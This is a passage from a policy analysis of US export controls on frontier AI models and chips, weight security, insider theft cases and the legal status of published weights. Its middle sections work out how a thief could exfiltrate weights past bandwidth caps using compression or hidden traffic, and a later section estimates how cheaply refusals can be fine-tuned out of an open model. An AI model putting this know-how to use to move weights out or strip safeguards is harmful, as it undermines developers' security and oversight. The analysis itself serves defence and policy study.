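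The government's best reply is that access gives customers something close to the technology if they can train a rival model on the answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can, with much work, recover the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model a controlled release. This comparison helps only with foreigners inside the United States, because sending object code abroad is still an export. For users abroad, the simpler objection is that only the model's answers leave the country.

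Congress also seemed to think that BIS lacked this power. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access to items subject to the EAR. BIS had lobbied for the bill, but as of mid-November it had not become law. It is awkward for an agency to ask for authority and then act as if it already had it, though the bill doesn't prove that BIS lacked the power, since a bill can also clarify an existing one.

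The order had other weaknesses. It covered the whole world, although the military-intelligence section concerns particular countries. The EAR define technology as what someone needs to develop, produce or use an item, but Lutnick did not identify any controlled item for which someone would need the models. Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from four members of the House, asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice steps that ECRA requires for emerging technologies. Kessler later testified that there had been no interagency review and that letters of this kind did not require one. His answer fits the military-intelligence ground better than the emerging-technology ground, which has its own procedure.

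The case for the order starts with what Mythos 5 can do. Anthropic itself says the model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Mayer Brown doubts much of the order but accepts that the public record gives some factual basis for fearing that foreign military intelligence would use the model. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* presents the argument that officials who think foreigners could unlock such capabilities should stop access first and settle the technical questions afterwards. Congress granted broad power over emerging technologies, and courts tend to give the government latitude on national security, as Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) cautions.

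The order had a strong legal basis where it covered the weights, which are subject to the EAR, and the foreign employees who handled them. Its basis for covering customers was much weaker. The danger was a good reason to act quickly, but sending a customer a reply from a server is still not a transfer of the model.

No court has decided the question. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued in the federal district court in Washington to have the order struck down, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its statutory authority. Legion dropped the case in July, after the government withdrew the controls.

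The threat may therefore work without a court ever testing the law behind it, because a developer has to weigh an uncertain victory against weeks without its best product. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show frontier models to the government before release. When a congressman asked how officials could make the next company cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal". OpenAI had already limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners on 26 June at the government's request.

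### A second attempt, through the chips

In November 2026, BIS repealed the control on weights and, in the same rule, tried to control another hosted service, the rental to Chinese companies of advanced chips in foreign data centres. The new control, section 744.24 of the EAR, applies to data centres worldwide and took effect on 19 November. BIS had already addressed remote access in a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, which allowed certain chips to go to China only if the recipient screened its customers to keep out prohibited remote users.

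A supplier now needs a licence to export advanced chips or servers if it knows they are going to a data centre that will give certain companies access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance" (TPP), BIS's measure of computing power. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The Vanguard USA puts the threshold at about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, which works out at 16,000 TPP per chip.

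Suppose a data centre in Norway buys 2,000 of these chips to serve European banks. The supplier does not need a licence under this section, but it must warn the data centre that a later change of use may require one. A year later, the data centre rents 800 chips, or 12.8 million TPP, to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. The data centre must now get a licence, although the chips have not moved. It would not need one if it rented out only 700 chips, or 11.2 million TPP. BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that share work as a single system, but a customer that rented 700 chips from each of three unconnected companies would apparently stay below the limit.

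The limit is low. Assuming each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, 750 chips would need more than ten years to reach the 10²⁶ operations in the repealed weights rule. The new control therefore covers much smaller jobs, such as adapting an existing model or running one for customers. WilmerHale notes that the 2025 rule treated more than twice as much computing power as a small order, which companies could export without a licence.

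BIS put the first duty on hardware suppliers because the hardware they ship is plainly subject to the EAR, so it did not have to claim that a calculation in Norway was an American export. BIS also has leverage over data centres that want more American chips. Operators that already served Chinese companies above the threshold had 90 days to get a licence or risk losing future supplies.

Some legal doubt remains. When an operator changes its customers, BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)" so that its controls apply. WilmerHale reads this as a claim to regulate the service itself and questions whether BIS can do so while the Remote Access Security Act remains a bill.

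### Knowing the customer

Both attempts depend on a private company finding out whom it is serving. Under the November rule, suppliers must ask whether a data centre's customers belong to companies from the restricted countries. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that if the data centre cannot or will not say, the law presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the rule also covers a customer that uses rented chips to train or supply models for one of these companies.

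Such checks are feasible for a company renting out 750 expensive chips, because few customers rent that many and they sign contracts. A company that sells access to a model to anyone with a credit card knows much less about its customers. Even when it knows who a customer is, the law may not require it to refuse service. The Atlantic Council, citing the *Financial Times*, says OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with likely ties to the Chinese military, but that list restricts the Pentagon's own purchases and does not bar exports to the subsidiaries.

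Developers set their own limits, so a Chinese company that one developer turned away could try another. Google allowed use in Singapore and Hong Kong as long as customers did not distil its models. OpenAI restricted access in mainland China and Hong Kong but served some Chinese-owned companies in other places where it believed it could enforce its terms. Anthropic also restricted access in mainland China and Hong Kong, and had reportedly acted against distillation through Singapore subsidiaries.

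The November rule closes only part of this gap. If the same subsidiary rented enough chips in a foreign data centre, the data centre would need a licence. But the rule would not appear to apply if the subsidiary bought answers from a model running in Virginia, since nobody would have exported the chips.

The Atlantic Council compares the problem to spyware. In 2013 the Wassenaar countries added spyware to their control lists, but some states had never joined and others enforced the controls loosely. Sellers set up subsidiaries where the rules were weaker. The Israeli company QuaDream, for example, used one outside Israel to reach European customers after export controls restricted it. The comparison shows how little a list of named companies achieves when anyone can register a new one. But the people evading controls on hosted models are mostly buyers rather than sellers, and an American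 developer can close a buyer's account as soon as it learns who is behind it.

For that reason the Atlantic Council wants resellers and business customers to disclose their real owners, and it suggests expanding BIS's Affiliates Rule. That rule extends the restrictions on companies named on certain lists to businesses they own by half or more, but it does not cover the Pentagon list. BIS had suspended the rule until 9 November 2026, according to the Federal Register (2025). Ownership checks would help most with large corporate customers, but would do little about a person who opens an account under a false name or an American who forwards the answers to someone abroad.

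## Why the transfer of a file is hard to see and stop

To enforce a control on the weights file, someone has to notice the copying while it happens or find the copy afterwards. Closing a customer's account does not stop anyone from using a copy they have already taken.

A company that exports advanced chips leaves a trail. It files customs papers, a carrier takes the crate, and an inspector can later check serial numbers at the data centre that was supposed to receive the chips and find out if a middleman diverted them. The machines that make chips are even easier to track. Flynn (2020), in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, noted that one company made a few dozen of the necessary photolithography machines a year, at $116 million each.

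Copying a file leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing. The Bureau of Industry and Security warned in the 2025 weights rule that thieves could copy stolen weights and send them anywhere in the world instantly. Yet it wrote the rule's grace period for freight, giving shipments already "en route aboard a carrier" to a port on 15 May 2025 until 16 June to arrive. A developer could have uploaded its weights hundreds of times in that period.

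### How long a copy takes

A model with 1 trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills 10¹² bytes, or 1 terabyte. A byte is eight bits, and network speeds are in bits per second, so on a line of 1 gigabit per second the transfer takes:

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 8,000 seconds

The transfer takes about 2.2 hours, or 13 minutes on a line ten times as fast. Many developers store weights at two bytes each, which doubles both transfer times.

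"Instantaneously" is therefore a slight exaggeration, and defenders can use the time a transfer takes. RAND (2024), in a study of protecting weights from theft, assumed that frontier models would take up terabytes and keep growing, which makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. A model's architecture, by contrast, is small enough for an engineer to memorise and take away.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described a control built on this advantage. The company limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, and it can block traffic when unusual use of bandwidth suggests a theft. It called the limits preliminary. Over time it expected to lower them until even an intruder who had taken over much of its network would struggle to get the file out unnoticed. The effect of such a cap is easy to work out:

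| Outgoing rate available to the thief | 1 terabyte (one byte per weight) | 0.5 terabytes (half a byte per weight) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 46 days |

The last column shows how compression helps the thief. Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, which makes it less precise. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) points to methods that use eight or even four bits per weight, and to a project that ran models with several billion weights on a laptop. A thief who compresses two-byte weights to four bits gets a slightly worse model but cuts the transfer time by three quarters. He would have to compress the weights inside the developer's network, though, which gives the security team another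 chance to detect him.

A developer cannot set the cap at zero, because it has to send answers to its customers. Suppose a service sends a million answers at once, each at 50 tokens a second and 4 bytes a token. That is 200 megabytes a second, which adds up to the size of the weights file every 83 minutes. A thief who hid the weights in 1% of this traffic would have them all in about six days.

Compression can help the defender because text shrinks well. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing methods based on language models reduce text such as Wikipedia articles to about a tenth of its size. Having a model shorten its answer before compression brought the size down to about 3% of the original. If the developer in the example compressed answers to 3% before they left the secure area, and lowered the cap to match, the thief would need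 more than six months to send the file using a 1% share.

They also tested a more extreme method, in which a small model outside the secure area asked a large one ten yes-or-no questions, so that only ten bits had to come back. On the easier benchmarks, the small model then solved between 23% and 72% of the problems that it had first failed but a stronger model could solve. On most of the benchmarks, however, it did about as well when it answered its own questions, which means that much of the gain came from giving it a second try. Developers can tighten their caps a good deal by compressing text, but they can't yet run a commercial service on ten bits an answer.

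No limit on network traffic stops a person from carrying the file out. A terabyte fits on a drive the size of a thumb.

### Intruders and insiders

An outside intruder has to enter the developer's network, reach the machines that hold the weights and send the file out. The developer's security team has the best chance of noticing, and a cloud provider that hosts the machines may see part of the intrusion. Access logs and traffic records will show the copying if the developer keeps them and the intruder does not alter them. The government will not know about the theft unless the developer reports it or an intelligence service happens to be watching the thief.

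Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND study, counts 38 distinct ways to get at the file. Developers can't simply disconnect the machines, since customers expect the service to be available at all times, but they can reduce the number of people and programs able to read the file. RAND points out that most work with a model does not require the ability to read all its weights, so a developer can let its staff run the model through an interface that resists copying.

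Employees may not need to break in. The best-documented insider case in AI is Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019 and took designs and code rather than weights. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that he uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. The files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. In December 2023, less than two weeks before leaving the company, he downloaded them to his own computer. A 2025 indictment alleged that he took more than 1,000 files, while Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* gives the figure at trial as more than 500.

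By then Ding had founded a company in China, Zhisuan, that proposed to build systems for training large models. Prosecutors said that while he was promoting it there, he had an intern use his Google badge to make it look as if he was in the office. Investigators could later date his uploads to the day, but he had been uploading files for almost a year.

A bandwidth cap would not have caught Ding. The trial evidence covered more than 2,000 pages, which at 3 kilobytes of text a page is about 6 megabytes and would take about 48 seconds to send even at 1 megabit per second. Export law would not have kept him away from the files either, because the deemed-export rule does not cover permanent residents of the United States, and Ding, a Chinese national, became one in 2021.

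In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. On 20 August the judge threw out the espionage convictions but let the trade-secret ones stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, while he was taking the files, that the Chinese government would benefit. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison.

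Both sides have appealed. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the Justice Department wants the espionage counts restored, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is challenging his conviction. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on the startup programme that had given it seed money, and on three other Chinese firms. Even with the defendant in California and a detailed record of his uploads, prosecutors found it much harder to prove whom he was acting for than to prove what he took.

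Weights are in some ways easier to guard than what Ding stole. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the RAND study, explains that a developer can keep weights on a few secured servers, whereas its techniques are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. The experts consulted for the paper thought that even weak adversaries could readily exploit human sources and careless employees. Anthropic requires two people to authorise access to its weights, so someone who wanted them would need a colleague's approval.

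### Foreign offices and licensed recipients

A company can also export weights during normal business, by copying them to a foreign office or to a cloud provider's data centres abroad. BIS expected that American developers might have to store models overseas to give foreign customers good service. It saw some risk of theft or diversion even at an approved company in an allied country.

The developer and the cloud provider would both have records of such a copy in their storage and deployment logs, but they may not think of it as an export. SIPRI notes that some companies and researchers do not realise that they are exporters. No official learns of the transfer unless the company applies for a licence, reports itself or undergoes an audit. BIS had used its red flag for cloud companies to try to make one of the parties ask questions before the transfer.

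The developer knows even less once it has given the weights to someone else. It has a contract and a record of the first delivery, but it cannot see what happens on the recipient's machines unless the contract lets it inspect them.

Meta's LLaMA leaked in this way in early 2023. Meta gave the weights to vetted users who had accepted its terms. By March somebody had put them on BitTorrent, a network in which users download files from one another, and copies also appeared on Hugging Face. Henderson and colleagues observe that this effectively undid the access controls. The Mistral leak of January 2024 also came through a recipient. RAND cites both leaks and writes that one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly in at least one case, "and arguably two". Neither leak is known to have led to a prosecution.

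No theft of a frontier model's weights in 2025 or 2026 was publicly known as of early December 2026. The unconfirmed June report about a China-linked group and Mythos concerned access to the model, and nobody has publicly shown that the group copied its weights.

This record is weak evidence of how many thefts there have been. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks were public from the start, but a developer that discovered a secret theft might prefer not to announce it. Suppose, with invented figures, that developers detect 30% of secret thefts and disclose half of the ones they detect. The public would then hear about 15% of secret thefts. If three had taken place, the chance that the public heard about none of them would be 0.85³, or about 61%.

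### Security in place of customs

Officials rarely see the transfer, so they depend on the company that holds the weights. In SIPRI's analysis, Brockmann says that exporters can comply only if they know the rules, control who has access to which data, and have internal procedures for checking transfers. These measures also produce most of the evidence of a transfer. A year later, an auditor can compare the list of people allowed to read the weights with the access logs, look for large transfers in the traffic records, and search company laptops for traces of the file. If the company deleted its logs after 90 days, there may be nothing left to compare. The thief's computers would hold better evidence, but they are probably abroad.

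RAND's 2024 study was an early attempt to set out how much security this requires. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security, and defined five security levels. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a company at level 1 can keep out amateurs, one at level 3 can deal with criminal syndicates or insiders, and one at level 5 can withstand a state that has made it a priority target. The speaker guessed that most frontier developers were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4. Developers don't publish their levels, so outsiders have little to check this guess against.

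Anthropic's commitments of May 2025 are among the more detailed. The company said it had more than 100 security controls, including the traffic limits, the two-person rule and a restriction that lets staff computers run only approved programs. Under its policy at the time, Anthropic would test whether it was "highly protected against non-state attackers" trying to steal weights. This standard did not cover sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. OpenAI published a framework in December 2023 that also ties safety requirements to what a model can do.

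Anthropic was open about these limits, but they are a problem for export enforcement. BIS controlled weights largely to keep them from foreign military and intelligence services, and Anthropic did not promise strong protection against the most capable of those. A government that relies on company security to enforce its licences would have to require stronger security or help companies provide it.

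According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, the SL5 Task Force has been building prototypes to turn RAND's highest security level into a standard that AI companies could adopt, and the Intelligence Security Lab is developing highly secure computing clusters. Company security teams also want stronger protection but are trying not to slow development.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied how companies could guard their techniques as well as their weights. At the top two levels of security, a company might need isolated rooms shielded against stray electronic signals, government-style vetting of staff and limits on where researchers travel. Some of these measures may be impossible without government help. The team expects protecting weights to interfere less with productivity than protecting techniques, because a company can lock up one file without restricting everyone's daily work.

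### Whether weights will go the way of pirated software

Copyright law has not stopped people from copying software, films or music, and a control on weights might fare no better. As Henderson and colleagues read him, Carrick Flynn argued that export controls on general-purpose foundation models would be ineffective because people could evade them in the same ways that they pirate software.

Flynn made a narrower claim in 2020 about general-purpose AI libraries, the toolkits of code that companies give away so that others will build on them. He observed that piracy is common even when a company has strong financial reasons to prevent it. The makers of these libraries had no such reasons, since they wanted as many users as possible. He expected controls to be easier to enforce, "though still difficult", on trained models built for a particular purpose, because their makers sell them and so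 try to limit copying.

A closed frontier model is as general as the libraries, but its developer guards it like a product, so it doesn't quite fit either description. RAND cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Flynn's reason for expecting little effort against piracy therefore doesn't apply to closed weights, but his warning that such effort often fails still does.

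The number of holders matters more than the developer's motives. A film studio earns money by putting its work in front of millions of people, any of whom may copy it. A closed-weight developer sells answers and can keep the file to itself. If each of n holders has an independent chance p of leaking the file in a given year, then:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose each holder independently has a 1% chance of leaking the file, an invented figure. The chance of at least one leak is about 5% with five holders and 63% with 100, and with 10,000 a leak is practically certain. A holder here is anyone who can copy the file, including an employee. A developer with one secure data centre and 100 engineers who can read the weights therefore faces a much higher risk than the small number of official copies suggests, and it can lower that risk a lot by removing most of those engineers'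 access.

Weights are also harder to use than a film. Just holding a terabyte of them in memory takes 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each, or seven if the thief has compressed the weights to half a byte each. This would deter a hobbyist, but not a large company or an intelligence service. The memory requirement protects smaller models much less, and people have run LLaMA on a laptop.

Once somebody posts the file publicly, the comparison with piracy becomes accurate, because everyone who downloads it can supply others and no licensing office can follow them all. Copyright owners can find pirated films because pirates have to tell people where to get them, but a thief who keeps stolen weights secret leaves no such clue. A control on closed weights has a better chance than copyright law of preventing the first copy, but probably a worse chance of finding it afterwards.

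This affects whether the government should impose such a control. Cremean (2026) argues that the government must consider how effectively export controls on AI limit the spread of the software in foreign countries. By that test, BIS could more easily justify controlling a model that one developer keeps on a few well-guarded servers than one already shared with dozens of partners.

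## Published weights and the limits of the law

A developer can remove a model from American export controls by publishing its weights, because the EAR exclude unclassified technology that the public can obtain and freely share.

Whether weights count as published depends on who can get them, regardless of how capable the model is. Meta initially gave the first LLaMA's weights only to vetted users, which did not count as publication. It offered later Llama models to anyone who accepted a licence that prohibited military use. That restriction probably does not affect the exclusion, because users may still pass the weights on. The exclusion also does not mention the owner's consent. If a thief posted closed weights on an open website, people who downloaded them later could argue that they were already published. No court appears to have ruled on this.

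BIS defended the exclusion in 2025 mainly by pointing to the benefits of open models. Reddie gives a more practical reason: nobody can contain the distribution of weights after publication. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a comparison of how governments treat open-weight models, likewise warns that developers cannot recall them. If 100,000 people had downloaded a model and a government persuaded 99% of them to delete it, 1,000 people would still have copies, and any of them could share the model again.

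The exclusion is only a regulation, however, so BIS could narrow it. The government has already made exceptions to it for some encryption software and for files used to make guns, and people challenged both controls in court.

### The encryption cases

In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program for encrypting email. American law then classed strong encryption software as a munition. Copies of PGP soon spread abroad over the internet, and in 1993 federal investigators began looking into whether Zimmermann had exported it illegally. They closed the case in January 1996 without charging him, and by then people were using PGP around the world.

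Zimmermann's supporters also found a way around the law. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995. The export rules issued the next year covered source code on a disk or online but not on paper, so supporters shipped a later version to Europe as books, and volunteers there scanned the pages and rebuilt the program. Nobody could do this with frontier weights, because at 3 kilobytes a page, a terabyte would fill more than 300 million pages.

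Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, challenged the rules because he wanted to publish the source code of Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, and a paper about it. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, recounts that the State Department refused permission for both. A district court held that the paper and the source code were speech under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, and suggested that even object code was. In 1999 a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed about the source code, because cryptographers use it to express ideas to one another. The panel expressly declined to decide whether object code was speech. It also objected that the licensing system gave officials too much discretion and applicants too little recourse to the courts.

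The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the panel's opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but they never decided it. The opinion has no legal force, although other courts still cite it.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for his course on computers and the law. Officials told him he could export a printed chapter containing the code without a licence but might need one for the electronic version. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange information and ideas. The court also noted that national security can sometimes outweigh free speech, and it sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether the export rules were unconstitutional.

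By then the government had largely relaxed its controls. In 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption off the munitions list and put it under the Commerce Department, and in January 2000 the department began to let people post publicly available encryption source code without a licence if they told the government where it was. A judge dismissed what was left of Bernstein's case in 2003. The courts never settled whether the government may require a licence before someone publishes source code that it considers dangerous, or whether object code is speech.

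The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that represented Bernstein, sees the cases as a precedent for AI and argues that limits on access to models raise the same constitutional concerns as the old limits on encryption. But the appeals judges relied on people's ability to read source code, and nobody can read a model's weights in the same way.

### Files for making guns

The later dispute over gun files is in some ways a closer comparison, because a machine can use such a file without anyone reading it. In 2013 Cody Wilson, the founder of Defense Distributed, produced the first 3D-printed gun. The State Department then ordered him to take the files off the internet (Blackman 2020, *The Right to Code and Share Arms*). People had reportedly downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days.

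Defense Distributed sued in 2015 and asked for permission to post the files while the case continued. The trial judge refused, and in 2016 the Fifth Circuit upheld the refusal 2–1. The majority reasoned that any files released in the meantime would never go away, so a temporary order would in effect be permanent. It did not decide whether the files were speech. The dissenting judge thought the government was unlawfully censoring publication.

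In 2018 the State Department settled and agreed to let the company post the files. Several states sued, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the change because the department had not followed the proper procedures. In January 2020 the government issued a rule moving control of such files to the Commerce Department, but the Seattle court blocked that too. The move took effect only in May 2021, after the Ninth Circuit lifted the order. BIS now requires a licence to post a file online if a 3D printer or other machine tool can use it directly to make certain gun parts.

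BIS could write a similar exception for weights above some level of capability. The Fifth Circuit's reasoning would help the government early in a lawsuit, since published weights, like published gun files, remain available permanently. But a control on weights would affect far more lawful activity than a control on gun files, which have only one use. A model that can help an attacker write malicious code can also help a student write an essay, so the government would have more to justify.

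### Whether weights are speech

How strong a justification the government needs depends on what the court thinks the law restricts. A law that targets speech for its content normally faces "strict scrutiny", which means the government must show a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn restriction. A law that mainly regulates conduct and restricts speech only as a side effect faces an easier test, "intermediate scrutiny", which requires a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing speech and allows the government to restrict no more speech than necessary. If no speech is involved, almost any reasonable ground is enough.

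Rozenshtein argues that distributing weights is generally not speech. Even a skilled engineer can learn almost nothing by reading billions of numbers, and has to run the model or analyse it with other software. The main purpose of weights is to make a computer do something. He also rejects the argument that weights are speech because they convey information about the model. The legal scholar Orin Kerr pointed out that the best way to explain a padlock is to hand someone one, but that does not make it speech.

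He allows for exceptions. He would apply intermediate scrutiny if someone published weights as a protest. A control might also violate users' rights if it stopped them from using models at all, but he considers this unlikely because most people use models through the cloud. That argument has looked weaker since June 2026, when a government order led Anthropic to withdraw the cloud service too.

In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, Paradis (2024) reaches the opposite conclusion for language models. He distinguishes algorithms, which tell a computer what to do, from weights, which he considers data representing a large body of speech that developers choose with care. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that curating and presenting other people's speech is expressive, and Paradis sees no reason to treat the curation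 of training data differently. He notes that a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different results from one trained on MSNBC.

Paradis does not think it matters that nobody can read the weights, since nobody can read the etchings on a CD-ROM either. Courts also protect music, which has no literal meaning. His argument covers only language models, and he leaves models of protein folding or Go to the ordinary rules on scientific data. He also thinks regulation could survive strict scrutiny, because the government has sometimes passed that test in national security cases.

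The comparison with a CD-ROM is imperfect because a player reproduces what someone recorded on the disc, while a language model writes new text that its developer never chose. *AI outputs are not protected speech* (2024) argues that a model's answers are therefore not the speech of its creators or its users, although the First Amendment gives some protection to tools that help people speak. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* also accepts that some laws on weights could be unconstitutional. So a court could treat weights as mainly functional and still require the government to justify a ban on publishing them. The government can win such a case. In 2001 the Second Circuit ruled that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against distributing it.

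This matters much less for theft than for publication. An employee who secretly sells closed weights to a foreign company is not addressing the public, and even a court that accepted Paradis's argument could uphold the employee's conviction. Paradis himself says that trade secret law would still apply.

### A licence with First Amendment safeguards

*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) proposes that the government build free-speech protections into any licensing system without waiting for the courts to decide whether weights are speech. According to the Lawfare summary in Dog Shirt Daily's *A Great Molasses Flood Update*, Vagle worries that officials could use export control, the only realistic tool the government has now, to restrict models with few checks. If the government lost in court, it could not regulate the release of weights at all in the near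 term, and Congress might lose interest in writing a better law. If it won, officials would keep a power that Vagle thinks the public should not want them to have.

Courts have already worked out what such protections require in other fields. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must decide quickly, go to court to block a screening and carry the burden of proof there. The Ninth Circuit panel applied the same standards to Bernstein's encryption program. Under ECRA, by contrast, the exporter has to apply for a license, and the statute exempts most decisions from the usual judicial review of government agencies.

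Suppose a developer had to notify BIS before publishing a powerful model, and BIS had 30 days to object. To stop publication, BIS would have to show a judge evidence that this model added a serious danger. That would restrain officials who acted on a rumour or a grudge. But a judge could later reverse a mistaken decision to block a model, and could not undo its publication, so a cautious judge might side with the government whenever the evidence was unclear. Vagle's approach would make an American licensing system fairer and more likely to survive in court, but it could not affect models that foreign developers publish.

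### Chokepoints after release

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of these models after their weights are published, but only if applied at the right chokepoints. Dog Shirt Daily's *Off to Cause a Kerfuffle* gives two examples from his argument: the supply of computing power and the services that help people customise models. Khawam expects open-weight models to remain widely available whatever the United States does.

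Computing power is the stronger of the two. Few companies make the chips, which are physical goods, and BIS can attach conditions to their sale. When BIS opened the way for H200-class chip exports to China in January 2026, it required cloud companies receiving the chips to promise not to transfer model weights trained on them, according to National Law Review. The November 2026 rule on remote access also requires a licence for large rentals of computing power to Chinese companies.

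But adapting a published model takes far fewer chips than training one. Take a model that uses 50 billion weights on each token, and suppose someone fine-tunes it on 10 million tokens to remove its refusals. Using the formula from the 2025 weights rule, the run takes:

6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁷ = 3 × 10¹⁸ operations

Sixteen chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would finish in about eight minutes, and no plausible limit on chips would prevent that.

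Using the model on a large scale takes more computing power. Reading a token takes about two operations per weight, a third of what training on it takes. A security service using the model to read 100 million messages a day, at 500 tokens each, would need 5 × 10²¹ operations a day, or about 145 chips running constantly. With about 750 chips, the November rule's threshold, it could read some 500 million messages a day. Chip controls could therefore limit surveillance of a whole country more easily than they could stop a small group from seeking help with a weapon.

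A company that customises models for others is also well placed to spot misuse, because it knows its customers and can see their training data. An American company that adapted a Chinese open-weight model for a foreign army would be supplying its own work, which the government could regulate even though anyone can download the original model. Such regulation would mainly hinder customers without their own engineers, since free fine-tuning software is as easy to download as the models. It would do little to stop the Chinese military, which can turn to China's own AI companies.

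The government could also act before publication, while the developer still has the only copies. NTIA's *Policy Approaches*, part of a 2024 report by the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, considered staged releases, in which a developer gradually gives more people access as it evaluates the model. *Beyond the Binary* proposes letting developers release models more openly only when a rigorous risk assessment supports it. These are the most promising controls on a model that is still private, but they apply only to developers within a government's jurisdiction.

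### What people can download instead

The strongest open-weight models now come from China. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, found in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. In July it judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 comparable overall to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released about six months earlier. National Law Review, which reports both figures, quotes CAISI as calling GLM-5.2 "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at the time of its release.

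Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and released its weights on 27 July. According to National Law Review, it was the first Chinese model to top a leading ranking of coding ability, outscoring Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) cites independent measures that put the model within one generation of the American frontier. The ranking covers only coding, so Kimi K3 could lead it and still trail overall.

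Many developers use these models. Chinese models handle about 61% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) puts their share at less than 2% in late 2024, though it describes the 61% as a share of usage among the top models. OpenRouter attracts people who want to compare prices and switch models, so its traffic is poor evidence about the many people who use ChatGPT directly. But downloads also suggest that Chinese models are widely used. People have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than a billion times, and about 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face build on them. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have built national models on Qwen.

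The June 2026 order gave Chinese developers a selling point. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and promoted it as a model that any company could download and run without regard to borders. The Japanese developer Sakana promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls" from its own model. Graylin and Rosenwasser say none of this was a coincidence. But Z.ai cannot have trained a model overnight, so the order can have influenced only the timing and marketing of the release. The order also gave foreign customers a reason to consider these alternatives, since Anthropic had just cut them off without notice.

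Congress acknowledged in ECRA that unilateral controls are usually less effective when foreign suppliers widely offer the same item. If a company in Jakarta can download an equivalent model from China, an American control denies it nothing, and the American developer loses a user. A control on American open-weight models would deny foreign users very little as long as the best Chinese ones are at least as good. Closed American models are still ahead, so a control on their weights would deny foreigners something, at least for a while.

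### What a lead of months is worth

A six-month lead can be valuable in computer security. Suppose a closed American model can find a new class of software flaw, an open-weight model can do the same six months later, and software companies need four months to fix the worst flaws. If the closed model stays secure and defenders can use it, the companies have time to finish. If they need nine months, attackers have three months to exploit the remaining flaws. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos for much the same reason, to give defenders a head start. Defenders would get another head start with each new model as long as American developers stayed ahead.

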